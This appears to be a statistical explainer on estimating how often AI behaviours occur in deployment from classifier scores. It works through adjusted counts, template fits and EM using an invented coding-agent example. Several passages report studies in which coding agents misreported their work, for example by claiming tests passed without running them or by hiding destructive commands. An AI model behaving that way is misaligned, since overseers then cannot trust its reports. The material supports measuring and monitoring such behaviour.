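# Estimating how often an AI behaviour occurs in deployment from classifier scores when the reference data do not match

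## What is being estimated, and why counting flags is not enough

Prevalence estimation means working out what share of a population has some property. Epidemiologists do it for diseases. AI developers and auditors do it for the behaviour of systems in use, such as how often a chatbot deceives its user or a coding agent misreports its own work. A popular system produces far more text than anyone can check by hand, so developers run a classifier over it. The classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that gives each piece of text a higher score the more it looks like the behaviour in question. If the behaviour is rare, the share of pieces that score above some threshold can be several times higher than the true rate or well below it, and collecting more data does not help.

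### Behaviour, unit and period

The goal is to estimate the prevalence, π, which is the share of deployment transcripts that show the behaviour. A transcript is the unit the analyst scores and counts, such as a single response, a whole conversation, or an agent run (everything a software agent does and writes on one task). A positive is a transcript that shows the behaviour, and a negative is one that does not. Deployment data are unlabelled transcripts from real use. Prevalence has a definite value only once the analyst has specified the behaviour, the unit and the period.

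Estimates of how often AI systems misreport their own work can differ widely depending on what is measured. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents had written in real development sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured a similar-sounding behaviour, "Misrepresenting Work Completion", in ChatGPT traffic for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They found it in 259.1 per 100,000 responses, or about 0.26%.

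The two figures differ by a factor of more than 140 but do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or fail to support it, so an overconfident explanation of a bug counts. Their unit is the agent's complete account of its work at some point in a session, which can contain many checkable claims. Williams and colleagues looked only at the last response in each conversation, left out traffic from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and used a language model as the judge. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) uses a narrower count, comparing agents' final messages with their command logs on small staged repositories. It pools three faults: claiming that tests pass without having run any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing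 files while reporting almost nothing. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, committed one of these in 5 of 18 runs, and most of the other agents never did. Eighteen staged runs cannot give a rate for real use, but the definition is tight enough that two people would count the behaviour the same way.

The choice of unit alone can change a rate severalfold. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are behaviours of users rather than of the model, but the arithmetic is the same. For suicidal thinking, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure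 only explicit ones, so the threefold difference cannot be attributed to the unit alone.

No fixed factor converts a rate in one unit, such as runs, into a rate in another, such as users. Suppose 5,000 people start 20 agent runs each, and 500 of those 100,000 runs contain a false claim. The rate per run is 0.5%, but the share of users who have encountered a false claim is 10% if the 500 runs belong to 500 different people and 0.5% if they all belong to the same 25.

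Whether a rate is small also depends on the volume of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can undermine people's own judgement, found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations. If there are a hundred million conversations a day, that rate amounts to about 76,000 conversations daily.

A prevalence is hard to interpret without the dates it covers. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.4 traffic from 12 to 26 March 2026. For earlier models in the series, they also compared different weeks and found that rates often changed more during a single model's life than between that model and its successor. They warn that changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) complicate this comparison.

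### A worked example, and where the labels come from

This example is invented and uses round numbers. A developer has 100,000 agent runs from one month and wants to know in what share of them the agent claims to have run tests that it did not run. The true number is 500, so π is 0.5%, but the developer does not know that. The developer does have a classifier score for every run. To estimate prevalence from these scores, the developer must find out how the classifier scores runs whose status is already known.

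Known negatives are easy to collect because almost any run will do, but known positives are scarce. If the developer labels 1,000 runs drawn at random, about five will be positives. Collecting 1,000 positives that way would take around 200,000 labelled runs, twice as many as exist. Each label also takes work. Yang and colleagues had one author compare every report with the preceding conversation and tool records and another verify the result, yet they still could not settle whether sixteen of the sampled texts belonged in the study. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents running on eight different models, reports that most of the agents' claims of successful checking remain unaudited or unresolved, so its labels do not establish how often such claims are false in general. Rarer failures are even harder to find. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure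 occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

Labelling only the transcripts with high scores finds positives quickly, but only those the classifier already recognises, so the labels provide no information about the positives it misses.

So developers turn to proxy data, meaning labelled transcripts, often simulated or deliberately induced, that stand in for deployment positives and negatives. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor AI agents for misbehaviour, draws on 300 synthetic transcripts in which a trading agent, under pressure from its user, may or may not exploit inside information. OpenAI tests its models before release on conversations it picked because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it cautions that error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The same caution applies to proxy data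 generally, because the share of positives in a proxy set reflects how somebody assembled it and carries no information about π. A proxy set can still show how positives and negatives each score.

In the example the developer assembles 10,000 proxy negatives and induces 1,000 proxy positives in a test environment, then sorts their scores into four bins:

| Score bin | Proxy negatives | Share of negatives | Proxy positives | Share of positives |
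|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 9,500 | 0.950 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.040 | 150 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.009 | 300 | 0.30 |
| 4 (highest) | 10 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.50 |

This is a respectable classifier. Half of the positives land in a bin that only one negative in a thousand reaches.

### How the raw count goes wrong

A flag is a score above a chosen threshold. Suppose the developer flags everything in bins 3 and 4. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the classifier flags, here 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags, here 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01.

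We assume for now that deployment positives score exactly like proxy positives, and deployment negatives like proxy negatives. The classifier then flags 400 of the 500 true positives and 995 of the 99,500 negatives. That makes 1,395 flags, more than two thirds of which are false alarms. The developer counts the flags and reports a rate of 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.5%.

An FPR of 1% would matter little for a common behaviour, but here negatives outnumber positives by 199 to 1, so the negatives flagged by mistake outnumber the positives flagged correctly. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

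In symbols, as Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, write it (with the letters changed),

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

which an analyst who knows both error rates can solve for π. The raw count skips that step and treats the left-hand side as if it were π.

The natural reaction to so many false alarms is to raise the threshold. These are the results for each choice, with expected counts to the nearest whole number:

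| Bins flagged | TPR | FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Raw count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.050 | 475 | 4,975 | 5.45% |
| 3 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 400 | 995 | 1.40% |
| 4 only | 0.50 | 0.001 | 250 | 100 | 0.35% |

The strictest threshold removes nearly all the false alarms but also misses half of the cases the developer was looking for, so the count is now 30% too low instead of nearly three times too high. Some threshold inside bin 3 would presumably balance false alarms against misses and give the correct count, but the developer cannot find it without knowing π.

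A threshold that happens to give the right answer will stop doing so when the true rate changes. Flagging only bin 4 gives the right answer when π is about 0.2%, because the classifier misses 100 of the 200 positives and raises about 100 false alarms. If the true rate rises to 0.5%, the flagged share rises only to 0.35%, and if the true rate falls to zero, the flagged share is still 0.1%.

The raw count also tracks changes in the true rate badly. With bins 3 and 4 flagged, a doubling of the true rate from 0.5% to 1% raises the number of flags from 1,395 to 1,790, an increase of only 28%. If the developer fixes the problem completely, 1,000 flags remain, so a dashboard would show only a modest improvement. Collecting more data does not correct the error. At a true rate of 0.5%, ten million runs would still give a flag rate of 1.4%, with a much narrower error bar around the wrong number.

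*Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows that the raw count of flags is biased unless false positives and false negatives cancel out, which they rarely do. Williams and colleagues state that their published rates are the outputs of fixed grading procedures which may be imperfect. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports. But if a grader wrongly flagged just one honest response in a thousand, about 100 of the 259 flags per 100,000 for misrepresented work would be false alarms. That error rate is hypothetical, but it shows that when a behaviour is this rare, even a small false positive rate can make the flag rate a poor estimate of prevalence.

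### An old problem under several names

The problem comes from outside AI safety. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (Tasche, 2016) traces concern with changing class shares back to at least the 1960s. In machine learning the task is called quantification, a term that *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) credits to a 2005 paper by George Forman. The 2023 paper also lists "class prior estimation" and "class distribution estimation" as synonyms, and calls the raw count of flags "classify and count".

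Quantification produces one number for a whole batch of cases, while classification gives a verdict on each case. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021) compares classification to finding the needle in the haystack and quantification to characterising the haystack. A classifier can be accurate on individual runs and still estimate prevalence badly. In the example, a classifier that never flags anything classifies 99.5% of runs correctly, compared with 98.9% for flagging bins 3 and 4, but it puts the prevalence at zero. Conversely, a classifier can be wrong about many runs and still produce the right total if its errors cancel out.

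That last possibility led some researchers to propose training classifiers so that their mistakes would cancel, which would make later correction unnecessary. In the experiments Tasche reviews, two teams found such classifiers at least comparable to corrected counts, and another found that correction still helped. His own analysis shows why the idea has limited use. It can work in principle if the classifier's count is right on the training data and the new data have the same, or nearly the same, prevalence as the training data. But an analyst who knew that the second condition held would already know the approximate prevalence and have little need to estimate it. Schumacher and colleagues later compared 24 methods on 40 datasets and found that classifiers tuned for counting did worse on average than the best alternatives.

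### Two ways for labelled and deployment data to differ

If the labelled data were a random sample of deployment, the analyst could estimate prevalence as the share of labelled examples that are positive. In the example, that share is 1,000 out of 11,000, or 9.1%, about eighteen times the true prevalence. Another method is needed because the two datasets differ, and the literature classifies such differences by what stays the same in both.

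Label shift (also called "prior probability shift") is a change in prevalence only. The distribution of scores among positives stays the same, as does the distribution among negatives. For example, label shift would occur if an update made a coding agent invent test results twice as often, but in the same situations and with the same sort of wording.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the chance that any given input is a positive stays the same. OpenAI faced this possibility when its researchers replayed old public conversations from the WildChat collection through newer models, as a stand-in for current private traffic. People who volunteered their chats in 2023 and 2024 may have raised fewer sensitive matters than today's users do, so the replayed set could show a different failure rate even if the model handled each kind of request identically. The mix can matter a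 great deal. *Who's in Charge?* found moderate or severe potential for disempowering the user in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in far fewer of those about software.

So far, the worked example has contained only label shift. Positives make up 9.1% of the proxy data and 0.5% of deployment, but each class is distributed across the four bins in the same way in both datasets. This assumption is optimistic when the proxy positives are false claims that a developer induced in a test environment, and methods that handle label shift well can fail when the assumption does not hold.

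## Correcting a count of flags with measured error rates

If only the prevalence differs between proxy and deployment data, the developer can measure the classifier's TPR and FPR on the proxy data and use them to correct the count of flags. Collecting the terms in π in the earlier equation, flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, gives flag rate = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR), and therefore

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

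This is the adjusted count. In the running example, with bins 3 and 4 flagged, it gives (0.01395 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.00395 / 0.79 = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is the true prevalence.

The same calculation can be done with counts of runs. If none of the 100,000 runs contained a false claim, the classifier would flag 1,000 of them. It flagged 1,395, which is 395 more. Replacing one negative run with a positive one raises the expected number of flags by 0.79, so 395 extra flags correspond to 395 / 0.79 = 500 positives.

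The choice of threshold no longer changes the expected answer. The formula turns the raw count at each of the three thresholds into 0.5%.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen set it out in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), using sensitivity (the TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR). Machine-learning researchers usually credit it to George Forman's papers of 2005 to 2008. According to *Unified Framework for Quantification* (2016), Forman worked on the problem because HP needed to track the changing mix of customer-support issues in its logs. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces the idea back at least to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck.

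### Dividing by the gap between the two rates

The denominator, TPR − FPR, measures how much more often the classifier flags a positive than a negative. If the two rates are equal, the flag rate is the same whatever π is, and the formula divides by zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the flags then contain no information about prevalence. The formula still works if the classifier flags negatives more often than positives, because the negative signs in the numerator and denominator cancel.

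When the gap is small, chance variation in the flag rate has a larger effect on the estimate. If chance moves the flag rate by 0.1 percentage points, the estimate moves by 0.13 points with a gap of 0.79. With a gap of 0.1, it moves by 1 point, which is twice the prevalence the developer is trying to measure.

When the behaviour is rare, the estimate is also very sensitive to the FPR, because the numerator is a small difference between two similar numbers, 0.01395 and 0.01. The classifier flagged 100 of the 10,000 proxy negatives. If another sample of negatives had produced 120 flags, the measured FPR would have been 1.2% and the estimate would have halved to 0.25%. The TPR matters much less. Measuring it as 0.70 instead of 0.80 would have raised the estimate only to 0.57%.

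Forman dealt with small gaps between the TPR and FPR by choosing the threshold to suit the correction. *QuaPy* (2021), a paper on a software library for quantification, lists several of his rules. "Max" uses the threshold with the largest gap, "X" the one where the FPR equals the share of positives missed, and "T50" the one where the TPR is closest to 0.5. "Median sweep" calculates an estimate at every threshold and takes the median, and a variant leaves out thresholds where the gap is 0.25 or less.

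In the running example, Max and X both flag bins 2, 3 and 4, where the gap is 0.90. T50 flags only bin 4, where the gap is about 0.50. Flagging only bin 4 is better here despite the narrower gap, because it gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points, compared with about 0.25 for all three bins. The error is smaller because the developer can estimate an FPR of 0.1% much more precisely, in absolute terms, than one of 5%. For rare behaviours, a low FPR usually matters more than a high TPR.

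### Estimates below zero

If the TPR and FPR are both right, the expected flag rate lies between them, because it is a weighted average of the two. An observed flag rate below the measured FPR gives a negative prevalence estimate, and one above the measured TPR gives an estimate above 100%.

Edwards and colleagues give an example that comes close to the lower limit. In a study in East Africa, 225 pregnant participants took a rapid HIV test and 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the test had wrongly flagged one more of those 32 people, the measured FPR would have been 6.3% and the estimate about −1%.

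Impossible estimates can result from small samples or, as Edwards and colleagues note, from error rates measured on validation data that do not carry over to the study population. A negative estimate is therefore worth investigating, especially when the samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Analysts commonly replace negative estimates with zero, which is called clipping. This improves a single negative estimate, since zero is always closer to the true rate. But clipping raises the average of several estimates. If two monthly estimates are −0.1% and +0.1%, their average is zero before clipping and 0.05% after.

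Clipping negative estimates to zero biases the average most when the behaviour is absent or nearly so. Suppose the developer in the running example has eliminated false claims and repeats the whole exercise many times with fresh samples. The estimates would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.13 percentage points, and roughly half would be negative. Clipping those would raise the average to about 0.05%. A company that audited fifty products and averaged the clipped results would probably report a positive rate even if none of the products made false claims. At a true prevalence of 0.5% the bias nearly vanishes, because an estimate would have to be almost four standard deviations too low to be negative. It seems sensible to use unclipped estimates for averages and comparisons, and to clip only the headline figure.

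### Why a change in prevalence does no harm

The adjusted count uses only the TPR and FPR from the proxy data. Each is measured within a single class, so the share of positives in the proxy set, 9.1% in the example, doesn't enter the formula. If the developer induced ten times as many false claims, the expected estimate would be the same.

Many classifiers report the probability that each transcript is a positive, and a popular alternative way to estimate prevalence is to average these probabilities over deployment. Unlike the corrected count, this average depends on how common positives were in the data used to set the probabilities, although it seems to use more information than a count of flags.

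Suppose the developer turns each score bin into a probability using a calibration curve, which is the share of positives among transcripts with a given score. The proxy data give one curve, but the true curve in deployment is very different:

| Score bin | Positives in proxy data | Runs in deployment | Positives in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 94,550 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 27% | 4,055 | 1.8% |
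| 3 | 77% | 1,045 | 14% |
| 4 | 98% | 350 | 72% |

A run in bin 3 is probably positive in the proxy data but probably negative in deployment, even though the distribution of scores within each class is the same in both. Averaging the proxy probabilities over the deployment runs gives an estimate of 2.7%, which is more than five times the true prevalence and further from it than the raw count of flags.

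The same correction works for the average probability. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification* (2019) gives a version of the adjusted count that replaces the flag rate with this average, and the TPR and FPR with the average probabilities among known positives and known negatives. In the example, the averages for known positives and known negatives are 0.762 and 0.024, and the corrected estimate is again 0.5%.

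*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods when prevalence differs between the calibration and test data. A language model judges whether other models' responses are correct, so a positive is a correct response. The simulated judge approved 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones. Half the test responses were correct, while the share of correct responses in the labelled calibration data, which serve as the proxy data, varied from 25% to 75%. Each run used 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration responses, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 runs.

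The table below shows the answer each method should give on average at the two extremes, calculated directly from the settings. The right answer is always 50%.

| Method | Calibration data 25% correct | Calibration data 75% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Share the judge approves | 60% | 60% |
| Share correct in the calibration data | 25% | 75% |
| Share approved, shifted by the judge's average error in calibration | 40% | 60% |
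| Average of calibrated probabilities | 32% | 66% |
| Adjusted count | 50% | 50% |

In the simulation, too, only the adjusted count stayed unbiased throughout. Lee and colleagues gave the judge the same error rates in both datasets, so this checks the algebra more than it tests real judges. They acknowledge that response length, style or type of prompt could change those rates in practice.

The correction also adds noise, which sometimes outweighs its benefit. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred their answers, using a language model's verdicts in place of the human votes. They set aside a tenth of the human-labelled data to measure the model's error rates. With Gemini-3-Flash, the raw verdicts never reproduced the full human ranking in 100 random splits of the data, while the corrected ones did so in 37. With GPT-4.1, the raw verdicts succeeded in 86 splits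 and the corrected ones in only 46. When the researchers set aside 40% of the data instead, the corrected verdicts succeeded in 75 splits and the raw ones in 61.

A likely explanation is that if a judge makes similar errors on every chatbot, the raw rates are wrong but still in the right order, and correcting each rate with a handful of labels can change that order. An analyst who only wants to know which of two models misbehaves more may not need the correction, provided the judge's error rates are similar for both.

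### An audit of authoritarian leanings

In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) used the adjusted count to audit 17 language models for authoritarian leanings. In one test, the models responded at length to statements from psychological questionnaires, such as calls for more law and order. In another, they answered 1,000 realistic writing requests on political issues. Both tests produced free text, so the researchers needed automated judges to decide which responses were authoritarian.

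For the questionnaire responses, they used a panel of three language models, one each from the United States, the United Arab Emirates and China, and flagged a response only if all three agreed. They measured the panel's error rates on 200 hand-labelled responses. Because authoritarian responses were rare, they drew half of this sample from responses that a preliminary judge had marked as authoritarian, then reweighted the results to match the actual proportions.

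The panel had a TPR of 0.38 and an FPR of 0.03. Its members had higher TPRs when used alone, from 0.47 to 0.61, but also higher FPRs, from 0.07 to 0.12. The panel misses 62% of the responses it should flag, which is too many for finding individual responses, but it can be good enough for estimating prevalence if the 62% is accurate. However, the correction divides by the difference between the TPR and the FPR, which is only 0.35, so any error in the flag rate is multiplied by nearly three.

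GigaChat, a Russian model, had a corrected rate of authoritarian responses of 79%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 100%. This implies that the panel flagged about 31% of the model's responses. If the panel's true TPR were 0.31 instead of 0.38, the same flags would imply a rate of about 99%. The intervals for Grok 4.1 Fast and EuroLLM also reached 100%.

Einwiller and colleagues calculated these intervals with a joint bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing new samples, with replacement, from the existing data. In each round they redrew the model's responses and, separately, the hand-labelled ones, then recalculated the TPR, the FPR and the corrected rate. The spread of corrected rates over many rounds gives the interval. Redrawing only the model's responses would have made the intervals much too narrow, because it would have treated the estimates 0.38 and 0.03 as exact.

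For the realistic writing requests, the researchers trained their own judge on 80% of 296 hand-labelled responses. It had a TPR of 0.58 and an FPR that rounds to 0.00. The corrected rates here were far lower, at most 7.7%, so even a small error in the FPR matters. One model's corrected rate was 1.0%, with an interval from 0.3% to 2.3%. If the measured FPR was exactly zero but the true FPR is 0.4%, the corrected rate should be about 0.3%. Only about 59 labelled responses remained for checking the judge, too few to distinguish an FPR of zero from one of 0.4%. If the measured FPR was zero, the bootstrap cannot account for this uncertainty, because resampling a set with no false positives never produces one.

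### When the classifier flags nothing

A count of flags can be corrected only if the classifier flags some cases. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate passed or failed each test conversation, and human reviewers read the same conversations in full. In one batch the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two, a TPR (or "recall") of 22% (interval 6% to 55%). Pooling several batches gave about 18%.

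In another batch, of 100 conversations, the gate flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. With a flag rate of zero, the adjusted count becomes −FPR / (TPR − FPR). If the TPR is 0.2 and the FPR is zero, the estimate is zero. If the FPR is above zero but below the TPR, the estimate is negative. If the developer uses the rates measured in this batch, both are zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

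Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reported rate of 0% gives no upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. This is right for their gate, because nobody had grounds for believing it caught any defective conversations, but it goes too far as a general rule. Zero flags in 100 conversations are compatible with a long-run flag rate of up to 3.7%. If the developer knew that the gate caught a fifth of defective conversations, the true rate could be at most about 18%, which is a weak limit.

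The gate could not have caught most of them, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded check. It did not use the output of the language model that scored conversation quality. That model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes led to a failure. TPR and FPR for quality problems were therefore both zero by design, however good the model was. A developer could in principle count the notes instead and correct that count, but would first have to measure how often notes appear on sound and on defective conversations.

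Zhang and colleagues also work out the corrected rate for a gate that flags 10% of conversations. With a TPR of 0.20, the true rate would be 50% if the FPR were zero and 33% if it were 5%. Across all the values they consider, it ranges from 29% to 56%. They present this as an illustration only, because they had not measured the FPR and because their TPR is the share of recurring problems that the gate caught, whereas the formula needs the share of defective conversations that it flags. These shares can differ widely, since a single recurring problem may affect one conversation in a hundred or half of them.

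## Fitting the whole score distribution with templates

The adjusted count reduces every score to a yes or a no, so a run that barely clears the threshold adds as much to the estimate as the highest-scoring run. In the running example, about 14% of the runs in bin 3, just above the threshold, contain a false claim, compared with 72% in bin 4, the highest bin. A template fit uses all four bins and gets a more precise estimate from the same runs.

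### The mixture model

A template is the distribution of scores among proxy positives or proxy negatives, usually a histogram. Let p1(s) be the share of positives with score s, and p0(s) the share of negatives with that score. If each class scores in deployment as it does in the proxy data, the deployment scores have the distribution

m(s) = π × p1(s) + (1 − π) × p0(s).

Statisticians call this a two-component mixture. The developer observes m(s) in deployment and measures the two templates on proxy data, which leaves π as the only unknown.

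Summing both sides over all scores above a threshold turns p1 into the TPR, p0 into the FPR and m into the flag rate. This gives the equation behind the adjusted count, so the adjusted count is a template fit with two bins. With two bins, the flag rate is the only number to match, and one unknown, π, is enough to match it exactly. With four bins, there are three numbers to match, since the four shares must sum to one, but π is still the only unknown. In real data no value of π will match all three, so the developer needs a rule for choosing the best compromise.

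The developer can recover π if the templates are known and differ from each other. The mixture can be written as p0(s) + π × (p1(s) − p0(s)), so as π rises, the predicted histogram moves steadily from the negatives' template towards the positives', and each value of π gives a different histogram. If the templates were identical, the term multiplied by π would be zero, and changing π would not change the histogram.

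Knowing both templates is just as important. If the developer had the negatives' template but no proxy positives, a prevalence of 1% would fit the deployment histogram perfectly, provided that 50% of positives fell in bin 1, 9.5% in bin 2, 15.45% in bin 3 and 25.05% in bin 4. Any prevalence from about 0.47% to 100% would fit perfectly with some template for the positives, and more deployment data would not narrow this range. Only the proxy positives rule out the other prevalences, so the estimate depends heavily on whether they resemble the real positives.

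### A binned fit, step by step

The developer first chooses the bins, preferably before looking at the deployment scores, so that nobody can adjust the bins until the answer looks right. The developer then fills the templates by calculating the share of proxy positives and of proxy negatives in each bin. The table of proxy data in the first section already contains both. Next, the developer counts the deployment runs in each bin, which in the example gives 94,550, 4,055, 1,045 and 350.

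For any trial value of π, the mixture gives the share of runs that each bin should contain. The likelihood is the probability of the observed counts if that value were true. For a fixed total number of runs the counts follow a multinomial distribution, the extension of the binomial to more than two outcomes, and the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L(π) = Σ n_b × ln[π × p1_b + (1 − π) × p0_b] + a constant,

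where n_b is the number of deployment runs in bin b and the sum covers all the bins. The estimate is the π that makes this sum largest. The table shows the expected counts for four trial values and how far each falls short of the best fit.

| Trial π | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Shortfall in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95,000 | 4,000 | 900 | 100 | 200.5 |
| 0.25% | 94,775 | 4,028 | 973 | 225 | 32.6 |
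| 0.5% | 94,550 | 4,055 | 1,045 | 350 | 0 |
| 1% | 94,100 | 4,110 | 1,191 | 599 | 71.9 |

The fit is perfect at 0.5% only because the example uses expected counts. Real counts would scatter around these, and the log-likelihood would reach its maximum somewhere near 0.5%. The maximum is easy to find because this log-likelihood has a single peak and π is the only unknown. As a rule of thumb, the values of π whose log-likelihood is within 0.5 of the maximum extend about one standard error on either side, which here is about 0.035 percentage points.

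### Where the extra precision comes from

If the templates are exact, the standard error of the fit is approximately

1 / √(N × Σ (p1_b − p0_b)² / m_b),

where N is the number of deployment runs. Each bin adds a term to the sum, and a larger sum means a smaller error. In the example, bins 1 to 4 contribute 0.9, 0.3, 8.1 and 71.2. Bin 4 holds only 350 of the 100,000 runs but supplies almost nine tenths of the information, because the positives in it stand out against very few negatives.

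The sum is 80.5, which gives the standard error of 0.035 points. Merging bins 3 and 4 into "flagged" and bins 1 and 2 into "not flagged" lowers the sum to 45.4 and raises the standard error to 0.047. The adjusted count would need about 77% more runs to reach the same standard error as the fit.

The two methods also weight individual runs differently. In the adjusted count, moving a run from bin 1 to bin 3 or bin 4 raises the estimated number of positives by 1.27. In the template fit, moving it to bin 3 raises the estimate by only 0.36, while moving it to bin 4 raises it by 1.79. If 30 more negatives than expected land in bin 3, a typical chance variation when about 900 are expected, the adjusted count rises from 0.50% to 0.54%, while the template fit rises only to 0.51%.

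The developer can get much of this gain without a fit. If the developer flags bin 4 alone, the adjusted count has a standard error of 0.037 points, almost as small as the fit's 0.035. But the developer would have to pick that threshold in advance, and the best threshold depends on π. At a higher prevalence, a larger share of the transcripts in bin 3 would show the behaviour, and the bin would be worth including. The fit adjusts the weights to the estimated prevalence. All these standard errors assume exact templates, and templates built from few transcripts add further error.

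### Signal and background in particle physics

Template fits are routine in particle physics. Physicists want to know how many of the many collisions recorded by a detector came from a process of interest (the signal) rather than from more familiar processes (the background). They cannot label individual collisions, but they can simulate both kinds and use the simulated events to fill the templates. *HistFactory*, a chapter of the pyhf tutorial, explains that physicists usually work with histograms when they do not know a formula for the distribution.

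HistFactory is a standard recipe, first published in 2012, for building such models. In its basic form, the number of events in each bin follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The expected number in bin b is

μ × signal_b + background_b,

where signal_b and background_b are the numbers that the simulations predict. The unknown μ is called the signal strength. It is 1 if the signal is as common as the theory predicts and 0 if there is none. The likelihood of the whole histogram is the product of the Poisson probabilities of its bins.

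The chapter's example has three bins, with 3, 4 and 4 observed events. The simulations predict 3.0, 1.5 and 1.0 background events and 0.7, 1.7 and 1.5 signal events. Background alone would explain the first bin but not the other two. The likelihood is largest when the signal strength μ is about 1.6, with a standard error of about 0.8, so these eleven events favour some signal but are compatible with a wide range of values of μ.

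In this model, changing μ adds or removes signal events without changing the background, so the expected total changes too, whereas the developer already knows the total, and each additional positive means one fewer negative. If the developer also gives the background a free scale factor, the Poisson fit gives the same π as the multinomial fit.

Real analyses are more elaborate than the running example. HistFactory can fit several histograms (called channels) together, and it can include extra parameters for ways the simulation may be wrong. Physicists use the recipe both to measure known processes and to search for new ones (Feickert, Heinrich and Stark, 2022, *pyhf*). Until 2018 it existed only inside ROOT, the physicists' own data-analysis software. The pyhf package made it available in ordinary Python and stores a complete model in a plain text file. By 2022 the ATLAS collaboration, which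 runs one of the large detectors at CERN, had published 23 full models in this format, so outsiders could rerun the fits. An AI developer could write the running example in the same format, as one channel with four bins and two samples, and an auditor could then check the estimate without seeing any transcripts.

### Matching histograms by distance

Machine-learning researchers arrived at similar methods by a different route. Instead of maximising a likelihood, they choose the π that minimises some distance between the mixture and the deployment histogram. The best-known version is HDy, by Víctor González-Castro and colleagues, which uses the Hellinger distance. Its square is, up to a constant factor,

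Σ (√x_b − √m_b)²,

where x_b is the observed share of runs in bin b and m_b is the share that the mixture predicts. The square roots give more weight to discrepancies in sparse bins. A gap between 0.3% and 0.4% contributes about 270 times as much as a gap between 94.5% and 94.6%. This is sensible, because a difference of 0.1 points is trivial in a bin that holds most of the runs and large in one that holds almost none. A companion method, HDx, matches the distributions of the input features directly and needs no classifier.

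DyS, which André Maletzke and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a general version in which the analyst chooses both the number of bins and the distance. Schumacher and colleagues used ten bins and the Topsøe distance, which had done consistently well in the original experiments. It compares each histogram with the average of the two:

Σ [x_b × ln(2x_b / (x_b + m_b)) + m_b × ln(2m_b / (x_b + m_b))].

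With exact templates and plenty of runs in every bin, the Hellinger and Topsøe distances give almost the same estimate as the likelihood, with almost the same standard error. Other distances can be much worse. If the developer in the example minimised the unweighted sum of squared differences between shares, the standard error would be 0.067 points, larger than the adjusted count's 0.047. This sum gives a difference in bin 1 as much weight as an equal difference in bin 4, although random variation is far greater in bin 1.

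### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from the average of the classifier's probabilities, which gave 2.7% instead of 0.5% in the example, and corrects it iteratively. Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker popularised this method in 2002, and some researchers call it SLD after their initials. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, points out that Peters and Coberly had studied the same algorithm in 1976.

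Let c_i be the classifier's probability for transcript i, and q the share of positives in the labelled data behind those probabilities, here 9.1%. Given a current estimate π, the analyst corrects each probability for the change in prevalence:

r_i = (c_i × π/q) / (c_i × π/q + (1 − c_i) × (1 − π)/(1 − q)).

The new estimate of π is the average of r_i over all deployment transcripts. The analyst puts this value back into the formula and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

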